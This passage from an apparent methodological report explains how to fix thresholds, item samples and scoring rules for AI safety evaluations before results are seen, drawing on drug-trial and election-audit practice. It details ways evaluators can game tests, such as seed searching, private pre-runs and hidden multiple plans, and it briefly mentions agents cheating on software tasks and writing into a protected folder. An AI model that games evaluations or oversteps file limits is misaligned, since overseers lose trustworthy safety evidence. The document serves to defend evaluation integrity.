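As the tolerated rate falls, the required number of items grows in inverse proportion. Kaur gives these figures for a clean result with a 5% chance of a false pass:

| Harm rate to rule out | Items needed, with no harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

For small rates, the number is close to 3/*p*, which medical statisticians call the rule of three. AdvBench, with 520 prompts, is large enough for the first row only. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would give no harmful answers to the 520 prompts 59% of the time.

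A widely used product may need a limit in the last row. A developer who receives ten million harmful requests a month and tolerates 100 harmful answers has to rule out a rate of 0.001%. Kaur takes 100,000 trials as the most an evaluator can run, and a model with that rate would produce a clean result on all of them 37% of the time. If the limit is below about 0.0014%, even a clean result on 100,000 trials doesn't halve the odds that the model has the higher of Kaur's two rates.

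The ceiling of 100,000 is an assumption, and automated tests of short answers might exceed it. But doubling it only halves the lowest rate that a clean result can rule out. Kaur does not claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, falls below that rate, because the true rates are largely unmeasured. For a harm that may fall below it, Kaur recommends stating that a clean benchmark cannot certify safety and naming the other evidence that supports the decision.

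Kaur's calculation also assumes approximately independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many items from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of items by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the average number of items in a family and ρ is the correlation between answers within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 299 requests carry about as much information as 157 independent ones, and the false-pass rate rises from 5% to roughly 21%. With families of 25, they are worth only 88, and the rate is about 41%. Kaur describes this use of the correction as a rough approximation. To restore the protection, the evaluator would need about 570 requests in the first case and 1,020 in the second.

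Whoever sets a threshold also has to state what it counts, such as prompts or answers. Kaur's example is Anthropic's report on Claude 2, which describes a test with 328 prompts and five sampled answers to each. Anthropic reported that the model gave a harmful response to four of the prompts. The report doesn't show how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, which matters because users receive individual answers.

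Skilled attackers can provide stronger evidence than a larger benchmark. Kaur illustrates this with a hypothetical attack campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A passive benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to match this at a harm rate of 0.1%. To claim evidence this strong, the evaluator would have to measure how often the campaign succeeds against a model known to be unsafe. Each campaign counts as one trial, however many prompts the attackers send.

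### No worse than a reference

An evaluator can require the model to be no worse than human experts or an earlier model, instead of setting an absolute limit. No finite test can prove that two rates are exactly equal, so the evaluator has to choose how much worse the model may be. Drug researchers call this amount the non-inferiority margin. They use it when an effective treatment already exists and giving patients a placebo would be unethical.

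The US drug regulator's guidance, *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (FDA, 2016), defines two margins. M1 is the whole effect that the established drug is expected to have in the new trial, estimated from past trials. If the new drug could be worse than the established drug by M1 or more, it might have no effect. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1.

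The FDA used this method for reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Past trials suggested that the established drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points compared with placebo. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval was 2.1 points, and the FDA used this more cautious figure as M1. It decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of that benefit, which made M2 1.05 points. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase in the death rate of that size, and the FDA approved the drug.

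Outsiders can check most of this calculation. Under the guidance, sponsors should generally include all relevant past trials, partly so that nobody can select the ones that give a convenient margin. An evaluator who bases a threshold on older models could similarly include every model that meets a published definition.

The 50% figure is harder to defend. The FDA acknowledges that companies often preserve half of the effect partly because preserving 60% or more would require impractically large trials. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) rejects a fraction as a clinical justification unless the sponsor considers what losing the rest of the effect would mean for patients. If a drug has a very large effect, losing half of it could be disastrous.

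The objection applies even more clearly to AI safeguards. Suppose a model complies with 60% of harmful requests without safeguards and 1% with them. A new version that preserved half of this reduction could comply with about 30%.

The FDA also treats the two margins differently after the trial. It would rarely accept a drug that failed to rule out M1, but it might accept one that narrowly missed M2, for example by ruling out a loss of 52% instead of the planned 50%. The FDA therefore keeps some discretion after the results are known, but it announces that discretion beforehand and limits it with M1.

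Comparing a model with an earlier one requires a larger test than checking it against an absolute limit, because both models' harm rates are uncertain. Kaur calculates that an evaluator would need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between harm rates of 0.5% and 1%.

Comparing each release with the one before it can also let standards slip. If each release is allowed to comply 1.2 times as often as the previous one, the compliance rate could be about 2.5 times the original after five releases. Keeping the original model as the reference prevents this. Human experts are a more stable reference where they do the same work, such as answering medical questions, but the evaluator still has to choose which experts. A model may also repeat a mistake to millions of people, so matching an expert's error rate may not be safe enough.

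### How often researchers justify their margins

In their guidance, the drug regulators tell researchers to fix the margin in advance and justify it. In *Room for Improvement in Conducting and Reporting Non-Inferiority Randomized Controlled Trials*, Wangge, Klungel and colleagues (2010) examined 232 drug trials and found that 97.8% reported the margin, but only 45.7% reported how the researchers had determined it.

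Later reviews found similar results. *Methods of defining the non-inferiority margin in randomized, double-blind controlled trials* examined 273 margins from articles published between 2000 and 2015 and found explanations for 42%. *Non-Inferiority Trials*, a 2024 review, found a justification in about half of the articles it examined.

Few researchers publish the margin before the trial. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) found that 3.0% of trials completed between 2010 and 2015 had a margin in their original registration. Among trials first posted in 2022 and 2023, 9.2% did (30 of 327), and only six of those 30 gave a justification. Some of the others may have fixed the margin in a protocol, but protocols are not always public, and Reinaud and colleagues did not search them. They recommend making the margin a mandatory field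 in the registry.

Many researchers who justify a threshold rely on precedent. *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?* (2025) examines protocols for trials in which death was an outcome. Only one protocol justified its margin on clinical grounds, and the others cited earlier studies with the same margin or gave no justification. The paper also describes a review of 67 such trials in which the margins ranged from 0.4% to 19%. The researchers had set all of these margins in advance, but doing so did little to make the margins similar.

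Following precedent limits tuning because the evaluator cannot invent a convenient threshold. But precedents range from 0.4% to 19%, so the evaluator can still choose among them, and the one chosen may have been set without good reason. The FDA accepts a margin from an earlier trial if the past data behind it are also relevant to the new trial. An AI evaluator could apply the same test by asking whether the earlier threshold was set for similar items, a similar number of users and a harm of similar severity.

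### Pass marks set by a panel

Examination boards for doctors and other professionals often set pass marks with the Angoff method, which William Angoff described in 1971. Each member of a panel imagines a candidate who is just good enough to pass and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The organisers average the estimates for each question and add up the averages to get the pass mark.

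If five panellists estimate 60%, 70%, 70%, 70% and 80% for a question, their average adds 0.7 to the pass mark. If the averages for 100 questions add up to 64, candidates need 64 correct answers to pass. In many versions of this method, the panellists discuss their estimates and then revise them.

The method ties the threshold to the items, so an organiser who swaps in easier questions also raises the pass mark, provided the panel judges their difficulty correctly. A fixed limit on compliances, by contrast, becomes easier to meet if the organiser replaces copyright requests with harassment requests, which drew no harmful answers in Zhang's experiment.

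For a safety evaluation, panellists could imagine a barely acceptable model and estimate how likely it is to comply with each request. They might estimate 0.5% for each of 249 of the 299 requests and 3.5% for each of the 50 borderline ones, which adds up to about three expected compliances. But a test that allowed three compliances would pass this barely acceptable model about 65% of the time. Exam boards can accept a roughly even chance of passing for a borderline candidate. A safety evaluator would do better to treat the panel's figure as a tolerated rate, here 1%, and calculate the test's size and threshold as before.

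Examiners have usually taught or worked with people close to the pass mark, but nobody has comparable experience with barely acceptable AI models. Panellists may also struggle to tell a probability of 0.1% from one of 1%, although the required number of requests differs tenfold between them.

The choice of panel is an evaluation parameter too. Ten qualified people can make up 252 panels of five, and an organiser who knows their views can pick a lenient one. To limit this, the organiser could publish a rule for choosing the panel before approaching anyone, and later publish each member's estimates.

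### Early, well argued and lenient

With each of these methods, an evaluator can choose and justify a generous threshold long before the test. This happened in trials of ximelagatran, a pill to prevent strokes in people with an irregular heartbeat. *Ximelagatran vs warfarin for stroke prevention in patients with nonvalvular atrial fibrillation* tested whether the drug was non-inferior to warfarin, the standard treatment, within a margin of two percentage points a year.

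Public Citizen, a US advocacy group that criticised the trials, reports that the manufacturer specified this margin in advance and assumed that 3.1% of patients on warfarin would have a stroke or similar event each year. Ximelagatran could then count as non-inferior with a rate of up to 5.1%, which is 1.65 times the rate assumed for warfarin. According to Public Citizen, the FDA's medical officer called the margin "too liberal" and wrote that the agency had not agreed to it.

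In its 2016 guidance, the FDA derived a margin for the same comparison from six placebo-controlled trials of warfarin. It estimated that a drug with no effect would raise the risk by a factor of about 1.90 compared with warfarin, and allowed a factor of 1.38. The trial's 95% confidence interval extended to 2.12, so ximelagatran failed to meet either limit.

A margin in percentage points also becomes more lenient, without anyone changing it, if fewer patients than expected have strokes. In a companion trial, the rate on warfarin was 2.29%. Adding two points gives 4.29%, or 1.87 times as high, which is almost the FDA's figure for a drug with no effect. An AI evaluator who lets a new model be "one percentage point worse" than the old one faces the same problem. If the old model complies 0.2% of the time, the new one can comply six times as often and still pass.

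A lenient threshold is harder to judge when there are good reasons for it. *Clinical Surveillance vs. Anticoagulation For low-risk patiEnts with isolated SubSegmental Pulmonary Embolism* is the protocol for a trial that leaves some small lung clots untreated. The researchers expected new clots in 0.8% of treated patients within 90 days and chose a margin of 3.5 percentage points. This margin allows a risk of about 4.3% in the untreated group, more than five times the risk expected with treatment.

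The protocol gives several reasons for its margin of 3.5 points. Blood thinners can cause serious bleeding, specialists would leave patients untreated at similar levels of risk, and earlier trials used margins of 3% to 5%. A patient group also considered a risk below 5% acceptable. These reasons help show that 3.5 points is reasonable, but they would support 3 or 4 points equally well. The researchers also cite the feasibility of recruiting enough patients, which has nothing to do with how much risk is acceptable.

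### Three remedies

One remedy is to have someone with no stake in the result set the threshold. For example, the FDA's margin for ximelagatran was much stricter than the manufacturer's. But independent setters also face practical limits. *Reserve antibiotics* reports that regulators set the margins for major antibiotic trials at 10 to 20 percentage points, and warns that these could let through drugs that are worse for patients. It attributes large margins partly to a shortage of eligible patients.

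An independent AI evaluator with a small budget might likewise choose a threshold it can afford to test. Some evaluators may also want an alarming result. The European Medicines Agency recommends consulting experts or patient representatives about acceptable differences, and an AI evaluator could consult people who would suffer the harm. Such consultation matters most where a developer's safety framework lets the developer set its own threshold.

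Outsiders can sometimes calculate a threshold. *Challenges of defining a non-inferiority margin* (Wangge, Klungel and colleagues, 2011) used the FDA's draft method and published placebo-controlled trials to derive a reference margin for drugs that prevent blood clots after orthopaedic surgery. Outsiders could do the same for an AI model if its developer published the expected number of harmful requests and the assumed damage from a harmful answer.

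Evaluators can also list the thresholds they rejected and explain why. If no compliance is allowed and the false-pass rate is 5%, a limit of 2% needs 149 requests, 1% needs 299, 0.5% needs 598 and 0.1% needs 2,995. An evaluator who chose 1% would have to say whether 0.1% was unnecessary or just too expensive. The European Medicines Agency warns against setting an "arbitrary achievable margin" when a trial cannot be large enough, and tells researchers to acknowledge that they cannot show what they intended to. Evaluators can still make their choice look moderate by listing only extreme alternatives, so a standard list of limits would work better than one they write themselves.

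Finally, the evaluator can publish a sensitivity table, which shows how the verdict would change with other limits. For 299 requests, it could look like this:

| Compliances observed | Upper bound on the true rate (95% confidence) | Limit of 1% | Limit of 2% | Limit of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 1.6% | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 2 | 2.1% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3 | 2.6% | Fail | Fail | Pass |
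| 7 | 4.4% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

An evaluator who had allowed up to seven compliances could still declare a pass after seven. But readers would see that the true rate might be as high as 4.4%, and those who tolerate only 1% could reach their own verdict. Producing the table requires no extra requests.

A table with several verdicts also lets a developer choose which one to publicize, so the plan has to name the threshold that decides the official result. Some evaluators set separate thresholds for ruling a danger in and ruling it out, and they need to fix both in advance. If the developer decides whether to release on the day of the test, the table comes too late to influence that decision. Critics can object to a lenient threshold in time only if the evaluator publishes it, with its reasons, well before then.

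## Fixing the items and the scoring, and proving it was done first

An evaluator who has published a pass threshold can still choose the items and the scoring rule. The evaluator can use a public random number to select the items. Nothing similar exists for the scoring rule, so the evaluator has to write it down in detail. Outsiders also need proof that the evaluator fixed the items and the scoring rule before seeing any results.

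### Drawing the 299 requests

Suppose the evaluator in the invented example has a pool of 3,000 harmful requests and wants to test the model on 299 of them. A fair draw takes five steps:

1. The evaluator freezes the pool as a numbered list and publishes the list's hash, a fingerprint that would change if anyone altered a single character.
2. The evaluator publishes the code that will draw the sample and names a future public random value as the seed, such as the number that a public randomness service will broadcast at noon the next day.
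3. The developer fixes the version of the model to be tested.
4. The random value appears.
5. The code hashes the seed together with each item's number, sorts the results, and takes the 299 items with the smallest hashes.

Anyone who has the list can run the code and get the same 299 requests. The developer has to freeze the model before the seed appears, because a developer who knew the sample could train the model to refuse exactly those requests.

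If the evaluator picks the seed instead, they can search for one that makes the model look safe. Suppose they have already run all 3,000 requests in the pool, the model complied with 30, and it would answer the same way again. About 4% of seeds give a sample that contains none of the 30, so the evaluator would have to try about 24 seeds on average, without sending the model another request. If the model had complied with 150 requests, only about one seed in ten million would work, but an ordinary computer could find one within hours. The published seed would still look random, like the one behind NIST P-256.

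A public seed doesn't help if the evaluator can still change the list after seeing the seed. Sorting the requests alphabetically, by date or by category gives three different samples. Removing a request shifts the number of every later one, and there are about 4.5 million ways to remove two requests from 3,000. Hashing each request's text instead of its number would make the order irrelevant, but adding a comma to a request the evaluator wants to exclude would give it a new hash and a 90% chance of dropping out of the sample.

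The evaluator has to freeze the list of items and the code before taking the seed from a source they don't control, as Million Dollar Curve did with lotteries. The plan also needs a fallback, such as using the next broadcast if the service fails at noon. Without one, the evaluator could declare an unwelcome value faulty and wait for another.

Even in a fair draw, a random sample may happen to contain few copyright requests, which models comply with more often than most other requests, so the plan can fix how many requests to draw from each category. The evaluator also built the pool, and if they filled it with requests that every model refuses, any sample from it would be too easy.

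### Dice rolls in election audits

Some US election officials already draw samples this way. In a risk-limiting audit, they compare randomly chosen paper ballots with the machine count. If the reported winner actually lost, the audit has at least a stated chance, such as 95%, of leading to a full hand count that corrects the result.

Colorado ran the first statewide audits of this kind in 2017. Each county first submits a manifest that lists its batches of ballots, with each batch's size and location. It also submits the machines' record of every ballot, with a hash of the file. State officials then hold a public meeting where people roll ten-sided dice to produce a 20-digit seed, which has about 66 bits of randomness. Published software turns the seed and the manifests into a list of ballots for county workers to find and read, so anyone with the same inputs can repeat the selection.

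Observers can watch dice roll without trusting a computer like the one an insider rigged in the Hot Lotto case. An AI evaluator could roll dice on a video stream for almost nothing.

The audits also have a stopping rule. If the sample doesn't support the reported result strongly enough, officials draw more ballots by a method they fixed beforehand, up to a full hand count if necessary, and cannot start over with a new seed.

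Election officials have an easier task than AI evaluators in two respects. Voters supply the ballots, while an AI evaluator has to decide which requests belong in the pool. Two people who read the same paper ballot also usually agree on it. Judgments of the same AI answers varied far more across Zhang's twelve sets of judge instructions, so a fair sample needs an equally firm scoring rule.

### What a scoring rule has to specify

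For the 299 requests, the plan could contain these entries:

| Part of the scoring rule | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Judge | A named model and version, with a substitute in case the provider withdraws it |
| Judge's instructions | The full text, with settings such as temperature |
| Unreadable judge output | Ask the judge once more, then have two people read the answer |
| Refusals and partial answers | Any usable harmful step counts as compliance, even alongside a refusal |
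| Cheating (in tests with software tasks) | Reviewers who cannot see the score decide which runs cheated, and the plan states how those runs count |
| Repeated attempts | One answer per request |
| Failed runs | Repeat once with the same settings, then count as compliance |
| Exclusions | Only requests that a reviewer finds faulty without seeing any answers, each replaced by the next one in the draw |
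| Weighting | Every request counts equally |
| Stopping | After 299 answers, or at the first compliance |
| Software | Fingerprints of the scoring code and the libraries it uses |

Stopping at the first compliance is safe here because a single compliance fails the model, whatever the remaining answers are. Stopping early because the results look good would raise the false-pass rate.

The entry on cheating needs particular care in tests of dangerous capabilities. Counting a cheating run as a failure, as METR does, lowers the estimate of what the model can do. That makes the model more likely to pass the safety test, so an evaluator who adopts this rule has to explain why it isn't too lenient.

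Software versions can change scores without anyone noticing. In *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning*, Mo, Zhao and Geng (2026) tested 3,520 rules for stopping a language model's reasoning early once it keeps giving the same answer, to see whether any saved computation without losing much accuracy. If one component of their grading software was missing, the program used a simpler comparison that marked 0.5 as wrong when the reference answer was ½. This lowered scores without any warning, so they changed the program so that it would not run without the component.

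They also found that an older grader had marked an answer to a mathematics problem wrong because it listed two terms in a different order. The problem appeared in six of the 18 combinations of model, benchmark and random seed. Correcting this one mark moved the average accuracy by 0.33 percentage points, about a third of the loss that their strictest criterion allowed.

The weighting made a larger difference. Their strictest criterion allowed an accuracy loss of one percentage point and required a saving of at least 10%. Among the rules within the accuracy limit, the best saved 0.21% when each combination counted equally and 9.13% when each problem counted equally. No rule passed under either weighting, but if they had required a saving of 9%, a rule would have passed only when each problem counted equally.

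A model's name may not be enough to identify it. Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, audited AI agents that carry out research. In some audits, the software requested "claude-sonnet-4-6", but the connection mapped that name to a DeepSeek model. They therefore identified the model from the provider's replies. For one model, the provider gave no version number for the weights, so nobody could later confirm that the same weights were still in use.

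Even the author of a detailed rule won't foresee every case. In one audit by Ning and colleagues, an agent created an extra file in a protected folder in one of 96 runs. The file held only public information, but under the original rule it left the audit incomplete and the verdict inconclusive. After seeing the scores, they changed the rule to treat such a file as an ordinary error, and the audit passed. They label this pass exploratory and report it beside the original verdict, so readers can see that the new rule came after the results.

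Another verdict changed because of a bug in the checking program, which had wrongly marked two runs as incomplete. The rule being checked required agents to read a file before first writing to it. Fixing the bug changed part of the verdict from inconclusive to a pass. Ning and colleagues disclose the correction but do not label this result exploratory, since the written rule stayed the same. They may be right, but people look harder for bugs when a program gives an unwelcome verdict. Testing the scoring code on made-up answers before the run would mean fewer corrections afterwards.

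### Committing to a plan without publishing it

The easiest way to prove that a plan came first is to publish it. But evaluators may not want to publish the requests, because a developer could train a model on them, either deliberately or by collecting them from the web with other text. A commitment lets evaluators fix the plan while keeping it secret.

To make a commitment, the evaluator generates a long random number *r*, called a salt, attaches it to the plan *d* and publishes the hash

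*c* = H(*r*, *d*)

After the test, the evaluator reveals *r* and *d*, and anyone can recompute *c*. Switching to another plan is impractical, because the evaluator would have to find a second plan and salt with the same hash.

The salt keeps outsiders from guessing what was hashed. If the evaluator hashed only the number of compliances allowed, a developer could hash 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 10, and see which result matched. With a 256-bit salt, there are far too many possibilities to try.

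The hash alone has no date, so the evaluator sends it to a timestamping authority, which adds the time and signs the result under an internet standard called RFC 3161. The authority never sees the plan. The evaluator can also enter the hash in a transparency log, a public list designed so that its operator cannot change or delete old entries without detection.

When an evaluator commits to a secret pool of 3,000 requests, it works best to hash each request separately with its own salt. The evaluator publishes the 3,000 hashes as a numbered list, and the public seed then selects 299 positions. Afterwards, the evaluator can reveal only those 299 requests and keep the other 2,701 secret for later tests. Readers can check that each revealed request was in the list and that the seed selected it.

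Secrecy also delays criticism, because outsiders can't object to requests they haven't seen. A list of 3,000 hashes could stand for 3,000 requests that every model refuses, or for 3,000 slight variations of one request. An independent reviewer who reads the pool in confidence could catch this before the test. When the evaluator sends the requests to a model running on the developer's computers, the developer may record them, so they may stay secret for only one test.

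### PRML, a small implementation

PRML (Pre-Registered ML Manifest) is an open format for such commitments in machine learning. Its developer, Cüneyt Öztürk, also maintains falsify, a free program that uses it. Before a test, the evaluator fills in nine fields:

- the version of the format
- an identifier for the claim
- the date of creation
- the metric, such as accuracy
- the comparison, such as "at least"
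- the threshold
- the dataset, with its hash
- the random seed
- the producer

The program rewrites the file in a standard form, so that differences in spacing don't matter, and hashes it with SHA-256. It can then obtain an RFC 3161 timestamp and an entry in Rekor, a public transparency log. After the test, the evaluator enters the observed score, and the program reports a pass, a fail or tampering. In one example from the documentation, someone lowers the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 after locking the file. The program reports tampering, although the observed score of 0.934 would have passed with either threshold.

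For the 299 requests, the nine fields would record the threshold of zero and the fingerprint of the request list. No field holds the judge's instructions, the treatment of partial answers or the stopping rule. An evaluator would have to put those in another document and include that document's fingerprint, for instance in the dataset file.

Öztürk explains in falsify's documentation that a receipt shows that the file existed no later than the timestamp, but not that the run happened afterwards. His August 2026 funding request on Manifund was therefore slightly too strong in saying that PRML does not prove a result correct but "proves the bar was locked first." In the request, he called the missing link between a commitment and its run the main remaining technical gap and asked for $13,000 to close it. The program had commands for linking the two by November 2026, but the documentation still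 listed this limit.

PRML had almost no confirmed users at that point. The current version, 0.7.1, appeared on 15 November 2026. Öztürk is the only maintainer. His project supplies four implementations in different programming languages, but nobody else has written one. The UK AI Security Institute lists a PRML add-on for Inspect, its evaluation software, and the OECD includes PRML in a catalogue of AI tools. Öztürk notes that these listings are not evidence of adoption. As of August, he had received no outside funding and completed no paid pilot.

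The project has applied its method to itself, with mixed results. In May, Öztürk publicly predicted at least three outside contributors within 14 days, got none, and published an account of the failure. He later said he would stop developing PRML and only maintain it unless, by 1 February 2027, he wins a paid engagement, an organisation requires PRML receipts, or an evaluation framework builds PRML in. The funding page originally gave a deadline of 1 December 2026 and counted only adoption by a framework. Öztürk disclosed the change on the page and said he had already made it in his internal records.

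The best objection he has heard came from an assurance firm, whose assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. If the client and the assessor both hold a signed plan, neither can easily alter it, so a cryptographic receipt adds little for them. The receipt is more useful to outsiders, who might otherwise have to trust two parties that both prefer a pass.

### What a timestamp misses

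An evaluator can test a model in private on Monday, timestamp a plan on Tuesday and run the official test on Wednesday. Suppose the model complied with three of the 299 requests in the private test, and the evaluator then commits to allowing up to seven. If the true rate is 1%, the model will pass about 99% of the time, even with a fresh public sample. The timestamp is genuine, but it shows only that the plan came before the official run.

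A fresh sample removes part of the benefit of a private trial. Of the 3,520 rules that Mo and colleagues tested, 478 met their strictest criterion on the problems set aside for training, but none did on the separate problems used for selecting a rule. An evaluator who privately finds a lucky set of requests will likewise lose that advantage when new requests are drawn. But a lenient threshold, or a judge that misses half the harmful answers, will help the model just as much on the new requests.

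Outside evaluators can rule out private trials by committing to the items and scoring before the developer gives them access to the model. A developer always has access to its own model, but it can commit before it finishes training, when the final model doesn't yet exist. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* has the same idea in its title. A developer that commits this early may still know roughly how the final model will behave from testing earlier versions.

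A timestamp also doesn't show how many plans the evaluator committed to. An evaluator with 120 possible analyses, as in the earlier example, could write a plan for each, timestamp all 120 hashes and reveal only a plan that produces a pass. Every check would succeed, and the false-pass rate would be the same as with no commitment. The salts make this harder to notice, because the 120 hashes look unrelated.

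Öztürk acknowledges in the documentation for the JavaScript version of falsify that a publisher could pre-register many claims and publish only the favourable ones. falsify's *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* treats this as a problem of conduct that a file format cannot solve. By default, falsify publishes the whole file in a public registry, where readers may notice other plans for the same test. A sealed option publishes only the hash and timestamps, which protects secret items but also makes it easier to hide extra plans.

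One simple defence is for the evaluator to publish the hash before the test, naming the model and stating that this is the only plan for that evaluation. An evaluator who later revealed a different plan would contradict that announcement. This defence doesn't reveal tests that the evaluator ran but never announced.

### An error budget for every start

Ning and colleagues deal with hidden attempts in their Discovery Certification Protocol, published in September 2026. They designed it to check whether an AI research agent needed its experiments to reach a reported result. An auditor gives fresh agents the same starting information, without the experimental results, and sees whether any of them reaches the same score. If none of *n* independent attempts does, the auditor can put an upper limit on the chance that a fresh attempt would succeed:

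1 − α^(1/*n*)

Here α is the accepted risk of error. With 96 attempts and α at 1%, the limit is 4.7%. With 299 requests, no compliance and α at 5%, the same formula gives a limit of 1%.

Someone could repeat such an audit until it passed. Under the protocol, the auditor divides a budget for the total risk of error in advance, and each audit uses its share as soon as it starts, even if it fails or remains incomplete. Timeouts, invalid answers and infrastructure failures stay in the record.

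Suppose an evaluator wants an overall false-pass rate of at most 5% but also wants to allow up to five attempts at the test. They can limit the rate to 1% for each attempt, which means a model has to refuse 459 requests in a row to pass, instead of 299.

The evaluator could also leave the number of attempts open by allowing the first a 2.5% risk and halving that for each later attempt. The number of requests needed would rise from 368 to 437, then 505 and so on, and the total risk would never exceed 5%. If the evaluator saw the model comply with the fortieth request and abandoned the run, claiming a crash, the next attempt would still have to be longer.

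Under the protocol, if an agent normally produces *k* candidates and submits the best one, all *k* count as a single attempt, and the fresh agents get the same number of candidates. By the same logic, an evaluator who reports the best of five samples has run only one test.

An error budget works only if someone sees every run that is started. The protocol therefore assumes that the people making a claim may try to game it. For a formal certificate, an independent authority has to approve the question, hold the secret test and secure the records before the run. Records from the model's provider can also reveal that a run was left out or the model was substituted.

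Ning and colleagues ran their audits themselves, without such an authority, and issued no formal certificates. Their experiments show that the records and calculations work, but not that an outside authority would catch a concealed run. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle, at least for small audits, since two of theirs, with 419 and 504 model sessions, cost $54 and $61.

In safety evaluations, a developer that tests its own model is also the provider, so the party with a reason to hide a missing start also holds the records that should reveal it. An authority could ask for access to the developer's computing logs, but it would still have to trust that they were complete.

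### Who keeps the record

Mo and colleagues recorded their plan and its hash in their own repository, and they state that they did not deposit it with a third-party registry. In Git, the most common system for such repositories, an owner can set the date on an entry and rewrite the history. So readers can verify that the hash has not changed only if someone outside the project kept a copy. A hash that only the author holds protects the author against accidental edits, but readers have little more than the author's word that the plan was not changed.

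Other arrangements provide more evidence:

| Where the record is | Independent proof of date | What outsiders can still see if the author deletes their copy | Shows other plans for the same test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own repository | No | Possibly nothing | No |
| Timestamp that the author keeps | Yes | Possibly nothing | No |
| Public transparency log | Yes | The hash and its date | Only if entries identify the test |
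| Third-party registry with the full plan | Yes | The plan | Yes, if they are in the same registry |
| Independent authority that logs every start | Yes | The plan and the record of runs | Yes, if the author could not start a run elsewhere |

A third-party registry lets other people find a plan even if its author never publishes a result, which makes an abandoned test easier to notice. A dishonest author can still test the model privately before registering, or use several registries. Some registries let authors keep a plan private for a time, which would suit an evaluator whose test items are secret.

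The missing registration probably matters little to Mo and colleagues' main result. They found that none of the 3,520 rules met any of their three criteria, and this remained true when they changed the weighting, ignored the cost of checking for agreement, or left out any one of the 18 combinations. A reader who distrusts the date of their plan can therefore see that several obvious alternatives lead to the same result. The date and completeness of the record matter much more for a developer whose model passes because it complied with none of 299 requests, and would have failed if it had complied with one.

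## What AI evaluation standards ask for and how far they are followed

Evaluators can prove that their choices came before their results, but few rules require them to. Since mid-2025, researchers and governments have published several standards for AI evaluations. Most call for evaluators to explain their choices, but fewer call for them to make those choices before running the evaluation. Almost all of these standards are voluntary.

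### Thresholds set before or after the run

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for the reports that developers publish alongside new models. It covers benchmarks that test whether a model could help someone misuse chemical or biological agents. McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and settled on 28 criteria. A report scores 1, 0.5 or 0 on each.

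One criterion concerns rule-in and rule-out thresholds, the scores that count as strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent. A report earns half a point for explaining whether the test could provide such evidence, and a full point if it also gives the thresholds, briefly justifies them, and states whether the evaluators set them before or after running the test.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical test of laboratory troubleshooting. A score below 60% rules out expert-level skill, because novices with a science background score 60% and the multiple-choice questions are probably much easier than real laboratory work. A higher score is only minor evidence of danger and leads to further testing. In the example, the developer registered this interpretation of the scores with an outside party beforehand.

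Suppose the model then scores 63%. A developer who had registered nothing could replace the novice baseline with an expert baseline of, say, 70%, and argue that only expert-level scores are worrying. Either baseline is defensible, but only the expert one would let the developer rule out the danger.

Another criterion requires the report to describe the results that would have changed its overall conclusion about a model's risk, called falsification conditions. For full credit, the report also has to state whether the developer pre-registered these conditions, either publicly or with a credible third party. In the example, the developer told the British and American government AI institutes in advance that it would raise the risk level if at least three of five conditions held, one of which was a score above the expert average on two or more benchmarks. A rule like this fixes in advance how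 results will be combined, which Protzko and colleagues had failed to do in their retracted paper.

Under both criteria, developers get credit for reporting the timing, whatever it was, so one who writes "we set these thresholds after seeing the scores" can get full credit. McCaslin and colleagues recommend setting thresholds first, to prevent "goal-post shifting", but they grade only the quality of reporting. A report on a badly flawed evaluation can meet the standard if it gives readers enough detail to find the flaws. Developers may also change a pre-registered interpretation when new factors come to light, as long as they acknowledge the change.

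If a developer discloses that it chose a threshold after seeing the results, readers can treat the threshold with more suspicion. Asking developers to state the order also makes it riskier to claim falsely that the threshold came first, because an employee or an outside tester may know the real order.

### Plans written before the run

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) sets out a protocol that guides evaluators through a whole project. Evaluators first set the goals, design the evaluation and write a project plan. In *PREP-Eval v1.0*, they then submit the plan to a time-stamped repository, where others may comment on it. After that they collect data, including data from pilot runs, and they complete the record when the project ends.

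Registering the plan before the pilot exposes some tuning that registering it afterward would hide. If an evaluator tries the judge on a few answers, dislikes the result and rewrites the judge's instructions, the registered plan still contains the original wording. A plan registered after the pilot would contain only the final wording.

Carro and colleagues describe the plan as "not carved in stone". Evaluators can return to an earlier stage, and the results of one round may lead them to revise the goals for another. They must document and justify each deviation. This flexibility suits exploratory work, but an evaluator could use it to keep revising until the model passes. Readers could spot this if the evaluator registered every round and published all of them, including the unsuccessful ones.

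The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators to put less in writing beforehand. Its July 2026 guidance tells them to specify what they are evaluating for before they develop or run a test, and to define precisely what they want to measure. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reports that the Network's members agree on the need to specify objectives first. It also passes on advice to be clear about which results would change the next step, which is similar to STREAM's falsification conditions.

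The Network's guidance allows evaluators to improve prompts and scoring rules over successive runs. They should record each change, the reason for it, and its effect on the results. An evaluator who tried Zhang's twelve sets of judge instructions would therefore have to disclose all twelve scores. But the evaluator keeps this record, and outsiders cannot independently check whether it is complete. The guidance also does not cover how to interpret results, including which score should count as a pass.

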